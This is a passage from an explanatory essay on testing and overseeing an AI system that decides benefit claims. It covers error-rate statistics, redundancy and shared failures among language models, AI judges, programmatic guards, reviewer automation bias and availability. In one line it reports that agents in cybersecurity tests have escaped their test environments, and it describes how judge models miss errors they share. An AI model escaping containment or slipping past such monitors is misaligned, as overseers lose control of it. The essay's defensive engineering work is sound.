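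The office still has to test the other 99% of claims, and its calculation depends on the layout's share staying at 1%. If a large employer adopts the layout and the share rises to 10%, the maximum contribution rises tenfold and uses up the whole target. For some conditions, nobody knows the share. If an office commissions 200 forged payslips and the service accepts 12, the office knows it needs a better check, but it cannot estimate yearly failures without knowing how many claimants submit forgeries. Pan and colleagues recommend such tests mainly for finding out how performance degrades and whether the institution detects, contains and recovers from the failure, which the office can check with a modest number of tests.

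### Releasing the service in stages

A new system can enter service before there is evidence for its whole working life. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a procedure called bootstrapping, in which engineers gather enough evidence for the first year, when few copies are in use, and then use that year's experience to support the next. An aircraft system may eventually need evidence for a billion hours without failure, but for only 100,000 in its first year. With strong prior confidence and conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of testing could support the first-year figure.

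The benefits office could begin with 3,000 claims, checking every decision before it takes effect. If it finds no serious errors, the serious error rate is below one in 1,000, and the office could send the service 200 claims a day while caseworkers decide the rest. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, the service would make one seriously wrong decision every five working days, which is as many as the target allows at full volume. Checking all 200 claims each day would occupy about nine officers. After another 135 working days without a serious error, the office would have the 30,000 error-free claims it needs and could let the service decide all 2,000 claims a day.

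Throughout this period, each claimant whose case goes to the service might face ten times the target risk, though still far less than the 3% assumed for caseworkers. The comparison would be less favourable if the service replaced something that already worked well. Bloomfield and Rushby also report Koopman's objection that bootstrapping is unsound when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and they agree that it needs justified confidence from the start. The office's version avoids part of this objection by checking each stage's claims in full before expanding.

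A decision counts as evidence only if the office finds out whether it was right, and some wrongful refusals never come to light. Suppose the service decided 500,000 claims in a year and nobody complained. If officers checked 5,000 of those decisions at random and found no serious errors, the year supports an upper bound on the rate of serious errors of three in 5,000, or about one in 1,700, because only the checked decisions count as test results. Staged release spreads the 10,000 hours of checking over a longer period and lets claimants benefit in the meantime, but it does not reduce the total.

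Stages also give engineers time to repair the faults they find. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running. This is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad repairs, because a policy of repairing faults can improve safety over many years even though no one can assume that the latest repair has worked.

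### Targets that testing can and cannot reach

Whether an institution can test a target failure rate depends on the rate, how many cases the institution has, and how much it costs to judge each one.

| Failure | Target | Clean cases needed | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong decision | 1 in 1,000 claims | 3,000 claims | 1,000 hours of checking |
| Seriously wrong decision | 1 in 10,000 claims | 30,000 claims | 10,000 hours of checking |
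| Seriously wrong decision for people with several irregular jobs | 1 in 10,000 of their claims | 30,000 of their claims | All their claims for six years |
| Wrong appeal deadline | 1 in 100,000 letters | 300,000 letters | About seven months of letters, checked by a program |
| Corrupted data that spoils a whole day's decisions | 1 day in ten years | 7,500 working days | 30 years |

The office can test for wrong deadlines to a stricter standard than for wrong decisions because a program can check the deadlines. People with irregular jobs make only 5,000 claims a year, so testing for this group is limited by the number of claims, not the number of officers available to check them. If the office checked all 5,000 and found no serious errors, it could show only that the group's error rate was below about one in 1,700. It could publish that weaker figure, or add difficult invented claims to the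 real ones, though these would provide little evidence about the error rate.

No number of clean cases can prove that a system meets a target of zero, such as the office's target for unauthorised access to files. Failures that affect every claim at once are almost as hard to test for, because a day on which 2,000 claims go through correctly counts as one clean day rather than 2,000 clean cases. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with everyday methods. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that they don't depend on complex software being extremely reliable. The office could, for example, make its mailing system stop whenever the day's refusals reach twice the usual number. Staff could test this in an afternoon by feeding in a batch of false refusals and seeing whether the letters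 stop, whereas learning how often corrupted data would spoil a day's decisions would take 30 years.

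## Redundancy and the problem of shared failures

The office's AI system makes serious errors on 2% of claims, far above the target of one in 10,000. Instead of waiting for a better system, the office could run three systems and follow the majority. This is redundancy, which early computers used in the form of three-way votes, and its benefit depends on whether the systems make errors on the same claims.

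### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three systems each decide whether to award a claim, and each is wrong 2% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are. If their failures are independent, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is each system's failure rate. With p = 0.02, the result is about 0.12%, or 590 wrong decisions a year instead of 10,000. A majority vote of five independent systems would produce about 39, which is within the target of 50.

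Now suppose that 30% of each system's failures come from one cause that affects all three, such as a rule that they all misapply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes all three systems wrong on 0.6% of claims, and no vote can correct them. On the remaining claims each system fails independently at a rate r of (0.02 − 0.006) / (1 − 0.006), or about 1.41%, so the vote is wrong with probability

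0.006 + 0.994 × [3r²(1 − r) + r³] ≈ 0.0066.

The error rate is 0.66%, or about 3,300 wrong decisions a year, and the common cause accounts for 3,000 of them. Adding two more systems with the same weakness would prevent fewer than 300. To meet its target with five systems, the office would have to ensure that the common cause produced no more than about 0.1% of each system's failures.

The accuracy of a majority vote among three systems depends on how often they fail on the same claims, so it can't be predicted from their individual failure rates alone. If each system is wrong on 2% of claims, the vote is never wrong when no two fail on the same claim. But if failures always come in pairs, and each of the three possible pairs fails together on 1% of claims, the vote is wrong on 3%.

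The program that counts the votes can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, treat its failure rate as the minimum for the whole setup, however many systems vote. If the office's vote counter gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, it adds about 500 wrong decisions a year.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Redundancy works well against parts that wear out, because two parts seldom wear out at the same moment. But copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In 1978 Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the output is chosen by vote. Its expected benefit depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

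The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

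Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguities in the specification had caused these mistakes, and in a preliminary analysis they found the common faults in programs from both universities.

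The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than it would if versions failed independently, but they did not claim that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

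### Why separate teams fail together

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown that programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. A program picked at random then fails with a probability equal to the average of θ, weighted by how often each input occurs. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

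P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. In practice, some inputs are hard for almost everyone.

The table applies this model to the benefits office. In every row, a single system is wrong on 2% of claims overall, and three separate developers supply the systems that vote.

| How the failures are spread | Vote of three is wrong on | Wrong decisions a year |
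|---|---|---|
| Every claim has a 2% chance of failure | 0.12% | 590 |
| One claim in 10 has a 20% chance, the rest none | 1.04% | 5,200 |
| One claim in 20 has a 40% chance, the rest none | 1.76% | 8,800 |
| One claim in 40 has an 80% chance, the rest none | 2.24% | 11,200 |

In the last row, voting does harm because most systems get the hard claims wrong and outvote the few that get them right. A claim could be hard in this way if its payslip shows monthly and yearly pay in adjacent columns and models from several suppliers all tend to pick the wrong column.

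### Shared failures among language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the radar experiment with AI systems that write code. They tried 69 combinations of coding system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while 115 such failures would have been expected if the programs failed independently. The main mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

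Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. If the same programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 averaged only 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program that longer acceptance tests would probably have excluded.

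Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, varied how much two AI agents had in common and scored their work by fixed rules, without using a model as judge. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, and each pairing attempted 6,000 tasks. Two copies of a small model from the French company Mistral failed on 39% and 37% of tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. Both copies failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

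A handoff can inflate this overlap, because the second agent starts from the first one's bad work. When two copies worked separately, both still failed on about 83–85% of the tasks that at least one failed, so each shared about nine-tenths of its failures with the other. If the office's three systems all shared 90% of their failures, voting would reduce the 10,000 wrong decisions only to about 9,000. The office's share might be lower, because most claims are far easier than tasks that a model fails almost 40% of the time.

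When the office needs an income figure rather than a yes or no, two wrong systems may give different figures, and staff can then settle the claim. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

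Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after accounting for common suppliers and, where known, common architectures. Their baseline of random choice underestimates how often models would agree if they erred independently, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. And if the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models that all give the right answer will appear to share an error. Still, the result suggests that an office may not get independent opinions by buying the best model from each supplier.

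An office should also compare a vote with the best single system available. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages and list the hazard codes for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with several codes, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in seven of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed once, when a lost call left only two models and one of them omitted a code. Voting corrected almost all the weaker models' mistakes but did not improve on the best model. Nine chemicals are too few to rank these systems, but a vote can be less reliable than its best member when the other members are much weaker. If failures are independent and a system that is wrong 0.1% of the time votes with two that are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.26% of the time.

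### Models that judge other models

An office may use a second model to judge the first model's decisions instead of voting with it. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. The overrating was often strongest for models from the judge's own supplier. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

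Suppose the office's system is wrong on 2% of claims and the judge on 1%, and the system is wrong on every claim the judge gets wrong. The judge then objects to only 1% of the system's decisions. The judge would also object to 1% of a perfect system's decisions, so the office could not tell the two systems apart by their objection rates.

Testing the judge on planted errors may not expose this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it judges. For the office, that means having officers check a sample of the decisions the judge approved.

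### Which differences help

A second copy of the same model adds little protection. In all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried, replacing one copy with a different model made failures significantly less likely to coincide. Choosing that model from another supplier did not reliably reduce shared failures further, but they tested only a few models, so the supplier may still matter in other cases. In the two comparisons by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others did, but only by about two percentage points in one comparison and seven in the other.

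Superficial variety among redundant programs may provide no protection against shared failures. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs written in different programming languages, where each program had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee's equation suggests that it is better to pair systems that tend to fail on different inputs. The office could read a claimant's income from the payslip with one system and take it from the tax authority's records with another. A confusing payslip layout or a late tax return would then affect only one of the two readings. The two sources still share some failures, for example when an employer reports the wrong pay in both. None of the experiments above tested a second source of data, so the argument for using one rests on reasoning about causes.

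Disagreement between systems with different weaknesses can also trigger an alarm instead of a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled wing surfaces on the Airbus A310. When their outputs differed too much, the programs disconnected the system, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. In the three-system example with a 30% common cause, sending every disagreement to staff would give them about 83 claims a day. If staff decided all of them correctly, about 3,000 wrong decisions a year would remain, almost all from the common cause.

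Some causes of shared failure lie outside the systems. Three models from three suppliers would all have raised Robodebt's unlawful debts if they had been told to average yearly income over fortnights.

The office can measure the overlap by running the candidate systems on the same 5,000 old claims with known answers. Each system will probably make about 100 serious errors. If 30 of one system's 100 errors also occur in another, the true overlap probably lies between 21% and 40%. The office can then choose the pair with the smallest overlap, but it should confirm the result on fresh claims, since the lowest of several measurements may be low partly by luck.

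A statistical model of dependence is a poor substitute for such measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a simulation in which a common model fitted the failure rates and pairwise overlaps of three components but not the way all three failed together. The model's reliability floor should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of aircraft.

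### The same person refused everywhere

When many institutions use the same model, they all lose it in an outage, and its mistakes can also affect the same people at every institution. Suppose 100,000 people are each entitled to help from a benefits office, a housing service and a hardship fund, and each institution wrongly refuses 2% of them, for a total of 6,000 wrong refusals. If the failures are independent, about one person is refused by all three. If the same model makes the same mistakes everywhere, all three refuse the same 2,000 people, and none of them can show one institution a correct decision from another.

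Kim and colleagues tested for this effect in simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rank 60 real résumés against real job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all employers had used one model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%, because they would all have interviewed the same people.

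Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject. Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which sharing a model had some benefits for applicants. Thirty employers with one vacancy each chose among the 60 applicants, so 30 people went without a job whichever models the employers used. When all employers used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose among them. People who were able to send many applications also gained less from doing so. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all employers used the same model, but seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

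These results weaken the case against shared models in hiring, but the measure of how much applicants liked their jobs excludes everyone who did not get one. The simulation also assumes a fixed number of vacancies, so one person's rejection leaves a place for someone else. That may be true of a waiting list for social housing, but wrongly refusing someone a benefit or other legal entitlement does not make it available to anyone else. When these refusals are concentrated on the same people, no one else's gain offsets the harm.

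The supplier of a shared model can repair a fault for every institution at once, but somebody has to find the fault first. An auditor who examines three institutions separately may find an acceptable error rate of 2% at each without noticing that the errors affect the same 2,000 people. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, while studies of several firms sharing one algorithm remain scarce. To find shared errors, institutions that use the same model could have an independent auditor match a sample of their refusals, subject to privacy law, and check whether the people they all refused were entitled to help.

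## Automatic checks, human review and failing safely

When similar models all make the same error, the office can't catch it by having them vote. A layered design uses different kinds of check, so an error must get past a program, a caseworker and a delay before it affects anyone. The misread payslip shows what each can catch.

The claimant earns £800 a month, and the AI has taken the yearly total of £9,600 as monthly pay. In a layered design, the AI can only propose a decision. It submits the income figure, the place in the documents where it found the figure, the rule it applied and a draft refusal, but it has no permission to send the letter. A guard, here an ordinary program that engineers can read line by line, then runs its checks:

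- **Arithmetic.** An income of £9,600 a month is above the limit, so the refusal follows from the figure.
- **Cited rule.** The rule exists and was in force on the date of the claim.
- **Identity.** The name and reference number on the payslip match the claim.
- **Authority.** The AI opened only this claimant's file, and the office allows it to propose refusals.

The proposal passes all four, because none of them tests the figure itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same weakness in self-driving cars. A guard that relies on the car's perception system cannot brake for a pedestrian that system has missed. The office's guard needs a second source, such as the tax record, which shows pay of about £800 a month. The guard blocks the refusal once it compares the figure with that record.

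The office should then defer the claim to a caseworker rather than ask the AI to try again. Repeated attempts work well when the check is complete, such as a program that tests whether a schedule has any clashes. If the check is incomplete, the AI may eventually produce a wrong answer that the check can't detect. The office should also defer claims with conflicting documents, illegible pages or payslip layouts it has never tested. These signs are safer triggers than the model's stated confidence, which often fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

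The caseworker reads the payslip and enters the monthly pay before seeing the AI's figure. The harder a later step is to undo, the longer the system waits before taking it. It can save a draft letter at once, but it holds a refusal overnight. It does not stop an existing payment or notify a landlord that a tenant's benefit has ended until a person has confirmed the decision and the claimant has had time to reply.

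Besides checking facts on file, programs can check how a decision depends on the claimant's details. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having an AI system state what would have changed its decision, for example "we would have paid you if your monthly income had been below £1,000". A program can then compare that figure with the income limit. They warn, however, that such explanations can be manipulated. The office can also rerun a claim with the claimant's sex or ethnicity changed and hold the claim if the decision changes.

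### How much to trust the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective. Designers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components to catch its errors. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Real designs lie on a spectrum between the two, depending on how much their safety argument relies on the model behaving well.

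One argument for placing little trust in the model is that repairs may never remove enough of its serious faults. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from Koopman of two systems that each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, so that minor failures become rarer while serious ones persist. A guard that compares incomes can stop a wrong figure whichever fault produced it.

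That expectation has not been well tested. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke rules less often, which is weak evidence against it, but their 26 airline tasks could not have revealed faults this rare.

One argument for assuring the model is that some decisions are hard for guards to check. Checking whether a doctor's letter shows that someone is unable to work requires understanding the letter, and a program that can do that is likely to be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards of this kind provide much weaker assurance. A better model also leaves fewer errors for guards to catch, which saves staff time. And when an AI system acts in many steps, a check on the final output may come too late. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that errors can accumulate from step to step and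 that some actions have irreversible effects. They look for controls at every stage of the system's work, including internal ones.

Nuclear plants show how a mixture can work. A control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range. If both fail, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system, but the other two make expensive emergency shutdowns rare. In the office, a better model and a second AI that rereads doubtful documents could reduce the number of claims the guard has to hold, but the office wouldn't have to rely on either for safety.

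In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby go further and call the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". Whether or not they are right, the office needs a guard because its model gets 2% of claims seriously wrong and the office can't wait for one that doesn't.

### Changing the minds and the rules separately

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested how much of a system's reliability comes from the AI and how much from the rules around it. They built a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A ledger checks every attempted act against the true state of the simulated world, then accepts the act or refuses it with a reason.

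In one set of experiments, the researchers changed how a tribunal handled evidence but kept the inhabitants' minds the same. The tribunal had to work out why mine faces had collapsed after saboteurs cut supports in the mine. At first it wrongly blamed innocent causes or people in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. The researchers then added a rule that preserved the reading each alarm replaced, so that the tribunal could tell a sudden alarm from a long-standing one. False attributions fell to four. The number of unexplained cases stayed at 28, so the tribunal had not simply become more cautious.

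In the other set, the researchers kept the rules the same and varied the inhabitants. They removed parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, killed and restarted them mid-task, replaced them with a language model and told them a falsehood. Inhabitants who believed the falsehood made 5,455 impossible attempts because of it, and the ledger rejected every one. Each run with believing inhabitants still wasted roughly 900 acts, while inhabitants set to distrust the source wasted none. The rules protected the record but did not prevent wasted work. Similarly, a guard can block every refusal based on a forged or misread payslip and still leave the claims undecided.

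Marsden and colleagues argue that it is worth testing whether the ledger refuses invalid acts under load, even though its designers programmed it to, just as it is worth testing the protections designed into a database. Some of their own protections were never tested this way. For example, the check against false reports had nothing to reject, because the language model reported 2,581 completed duties and all the reports were true.

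The ledger also held the true state of its world, whereas a benefits office's guard has only tax records, which may be late or wrong. Marsden and colleagues did not reward any agent for finding a way around the rules, but agents in real cybersecurity tests have escaped their test environments. A single simulated settlement can show that the reliability of the rules is separable from that of the agents, and how to test for this, but not how often the same is true of working institutions.

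### The reviewer as a component

A human reviewer is another component with a failure rate. People who check automated advice tend to accept it too readily, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

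| Radiologists | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. These figures do not transfer directly to an office, because the study's AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than the 2% in the benefits office. Reviewers might trust a system more and look less closely when errors are rarer, though this study did not test that.

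Other experiments point the same way:

- **Hiring.** People who screened résumés showed little bias when they worked alone but followed the picks of a severely biased simulated AI around 90% of the time, as the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports. The study had 528 participants, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.
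- **Diagnosis.** NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose ChatGPT answers were sound.
- **Data checking.** The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* is the closest to checking an income figure. It asked 2,784 people to accept or flag values that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports.

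In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that people's existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of whether they detected errors. People also accepted more mistakes when correcting a value took more effort. An office that makes caseworkers write a justification every time they disagree with the AI, but lets them agree with one click, should therefore expect to catch fewer errors.

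*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its answer, so the caseworker enters the monthly pay first. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A link to the line on the payslip is therefore likely to help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

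Reviewers also disagree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an AI application and agreed on 83.3% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.359 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An office therefore has to decide which answers are correct before it can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Using a second AI model as the reviewer would avoid fatigue, but it would make some of the same errors as the first.

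### Adding up the layers

Suppose the guard stops 80% of the AI's 10,000 serious errors a year. The other 2,000, or 0.4% of claims, go to a reviewer. If the reviewer catches half, 1,000 wrong decisions a year reach claimants, or 0.2% of claims. If the reviewer catches only a fifth, 1,600 do, or 0.32%. These two catch rates are close to the results for very experienced and inexperienced radiologists.

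The target allows 50 errors. With this guard, the reviewer would have to catch 97.5% of the remaining errors to meet it. If the reviewer caught half of the errors that got past the guard, the guard would have to stop 99% of all errors.

The office has to measure reviewers on the errors that get past the guard, because these are probably harder to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors that the guard stops but only 10% of those it misses. In a test on all 10,000 errors, they would catch half. In service, they would see only the 2,000 that the guard missed and catch 200 of them, leaving 1,800 uncaught.

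The calculation also assumes that staff decide the 8,000 blocked claims correctly. At the 3% error rate assumed for caseworkers, they would get 240 wrong, nearly five times as many errors as the target allows for the whole service.

Better reviewing alone is unlikely to close such a gap, so the office could restrict what the AI decides. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs AI to perceive traffic on an ordinary road but only much simpler protection on its own isolated track. Similarly, the office could automate only claims in which an independent record confirms every relevant fact. These might come from employees with one job and an unchanged household, under rules that leave no room for judgement.

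Suppose 60% of claims qualify, or 300,000 a year, and the AI gets 1,500 of them (0.5%) seriously wrong. If the guard recalculates each award from official records and misses one error in 100, 15 wrong decisions remain. That is half of what the target allows for this many claims, and it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer catching mistakes. By the 3/n rule, the office could support the one-in-100 figure by planting about 300 errors and seeing the guard stop them all.

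The remaining 200,000 claims contain the other 8,500 AI errors, a rate of 4.25%. If caseworkers decided all of them alone and got 3% wrong, they would make 6,000 serious errors, far more than the layered design would have let through. The AI is still useful for these claims as a second opinion. A caseworker decides each one first, the AI decides it separately, and a second caseworker settles any disagreements.

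If the AI and the caseworker make errors independently, both will be wrong on about 255 claims a year. They will disagree on about 14,000, or 56 a day. If the second caseworker gets 3% of those wrong, that adds 420 wrong decisions, for a total of about 675. But if a third of the caseworkers' errors coincide with the AI's, 2,000 wrong decisions will go out with no disagreement to reveal them.

The restricted design therefore meets the target for three-fifths of claims and misses it by a wide margin for the rest. It may not even make fewer errors in total than the original layers. But the office knows which claims it can decide to the required standard, so it can concentrate its staff on the others. People with irregular jobs will mostly be in the group that misses the target, which is one more reason to report that group's error rate separately. As the office finds ways to check more claims,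 it can move them into the automated group, perhaps with a different guard for each kind. Bloomfield and Rushby propose something similar for cars, with one simple guard for heavy traffic and another for the motorway.

### False alarms and workload

A guard also holds some correct decisions. If the guard in the original design wrongly holds 5% of the 490,000 correct decisions, officers would receive 98 false alarms a day alongside 32 real errors, so about three of every four held claims would have been right. At 20 minutes each, the 130 claims would occupy about six officers, who would also learn that most alarms are false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

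Many false alarms would come from differences that do not change the award, such as a tax record that is £12 out because of a late payment. The guard could calculate the award from both figures and hold the claim only if the two awards differ. The office also has to update the guard and the AI together. If the benefit rules change and only the AI receives the new ones, the guard will block correct decisions.

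Reviewing every claim that passes the guard takes far more staff time. The office would need about 84 officers to review some 1,870 claims a day, and only about one claim in 234 would contain a serious error. If reviewers catch half of those errors, the office spends roughly 156 hours, or four weeks of one officer's time, on each error they stop. Finding a serious error among the claims the guard holds takes about 80 minutes.

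*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a way to decide when a full check is worthwhile. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts by looking up facts. Each lookup counted as three minutes of work, and each missed error as ten hours. A complete check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If people behave similarly, a brief check has some value, but the experiment tested only an AI model.

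The office can do the same calculation only if someone puts a value on preventing a wrong refusal. Four weeks of an officer's time may be well spent to prevent an eviction and poorly spent to prevent a loss that a phone call would fix. Without an agreed value, managers are likely to keep the review but shorten it, since nine officers could get through all the claims at two minutes each. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same danger in military targeting, where AI systems can identify 100 possible targets a day, compared with 50 a year for people. The rules require human approval, but the number of targets makes meaningful oversight difficult.

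### When refusing to decide does harm

In Marsden and colleagues' simulation, leaving a case undecided was the safe choice because it spared innocent suspects. The tribunal had to judge some cases with no usable physical evidence. When it could consult the inhabitants' beliefs, it made false attributions in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 unexplained and blamed nobody wrongly. But an applicant whose claim is left undecided goes without money and usually has no decision to appeal against.

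The harm grows if staff can't keep up. Suppose the guard holds 130 claims a day and staff can clear only 100. After 100 working days, 3,000 claims are waiting, and a newly held claim will wait six weeks. The office therefore has to set the guard's sensitivity and the number of reviewers together. It should also review claims from people with no other income first.

The office could also make an interim payment of £100 to any claimant whose held claim has not been decided within five working days. Even if all 32,500 held claims a year reached that deadline and a fifth of the claimants proved not to be entitled, writing off the money would cost £650,000 a year. Demanding it back would save most of that but would leave thousands of people who had done nothing wrong with small debts.

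Anyone could trigger an automatic interim payment by submitting contradictory documents. To reduce this risk, the office could confirm each claimant's identity first and limit interim payments to one per person per year. Someone whose claim gets stuck twice in a year would then need a caseworker with the authority to pay.

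## Keeping the service running when the AI is unavailable

A guard that can stop bad proposals does not help on a day when the AI is unavailable and the office has only its caseworkers to decide 2,000 new claims. The harm depends more on the length of the longest interruption than on the total hours lost in a year.

### Availability in numbers

Engineers can calculate availability, the share of time in which people can use a service, from two averages, the running time before a failure and the time needed for a repair:

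availability = running time / (running time + repair time).

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying reliability measures, such as the mean time between failures, to AI. A system that runs for 99 hours and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99%. So does one that runs for 99 weeks and then stops for a week. Claimants would hardly notice the one-hour failures, because the office holds its decisions overnight anyway, but the lost week would leave 10,000 claims without a decision from the AI.

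The claims service works only when all of its parts do. If the office's own software and its link to the tax records are each available 99.9% of the time, and the AI model 99.5%, the whole service is available 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995, or 99.3%, of the time. That means about 61 hours of downtime a year. This calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, but the assumption matters little when the service needs all of them. Even if the other parts failed only while the model was already down, the service would still be down for about 44 hours a year.

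Each additional component that a service cannot run without lowers its overall availability. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted the mail, calendar and search tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365. Anthropic (2026) reported errors on many requests for more than 24 hours.

### How often the suppliers' services fail

The 99.5% in the example is close to one supplier's recent record. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% availability over the 90 days to 26 August for its API, the interface through which other organisations' software uses its models. That is equivalent to about 12 hours of downtime. For the 90 days to 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17%, or about 18 hours of downtime. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026.

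These figures cannot be used to rank the two companies because they cover different months. OpenAI also warns that its figures are averages over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so a particular customer may fare better or worse. An office should therefore log how many of its own requests fail. It would have needed that log on 14 August, when some users could not reach Anthropic's status page for about three hours.

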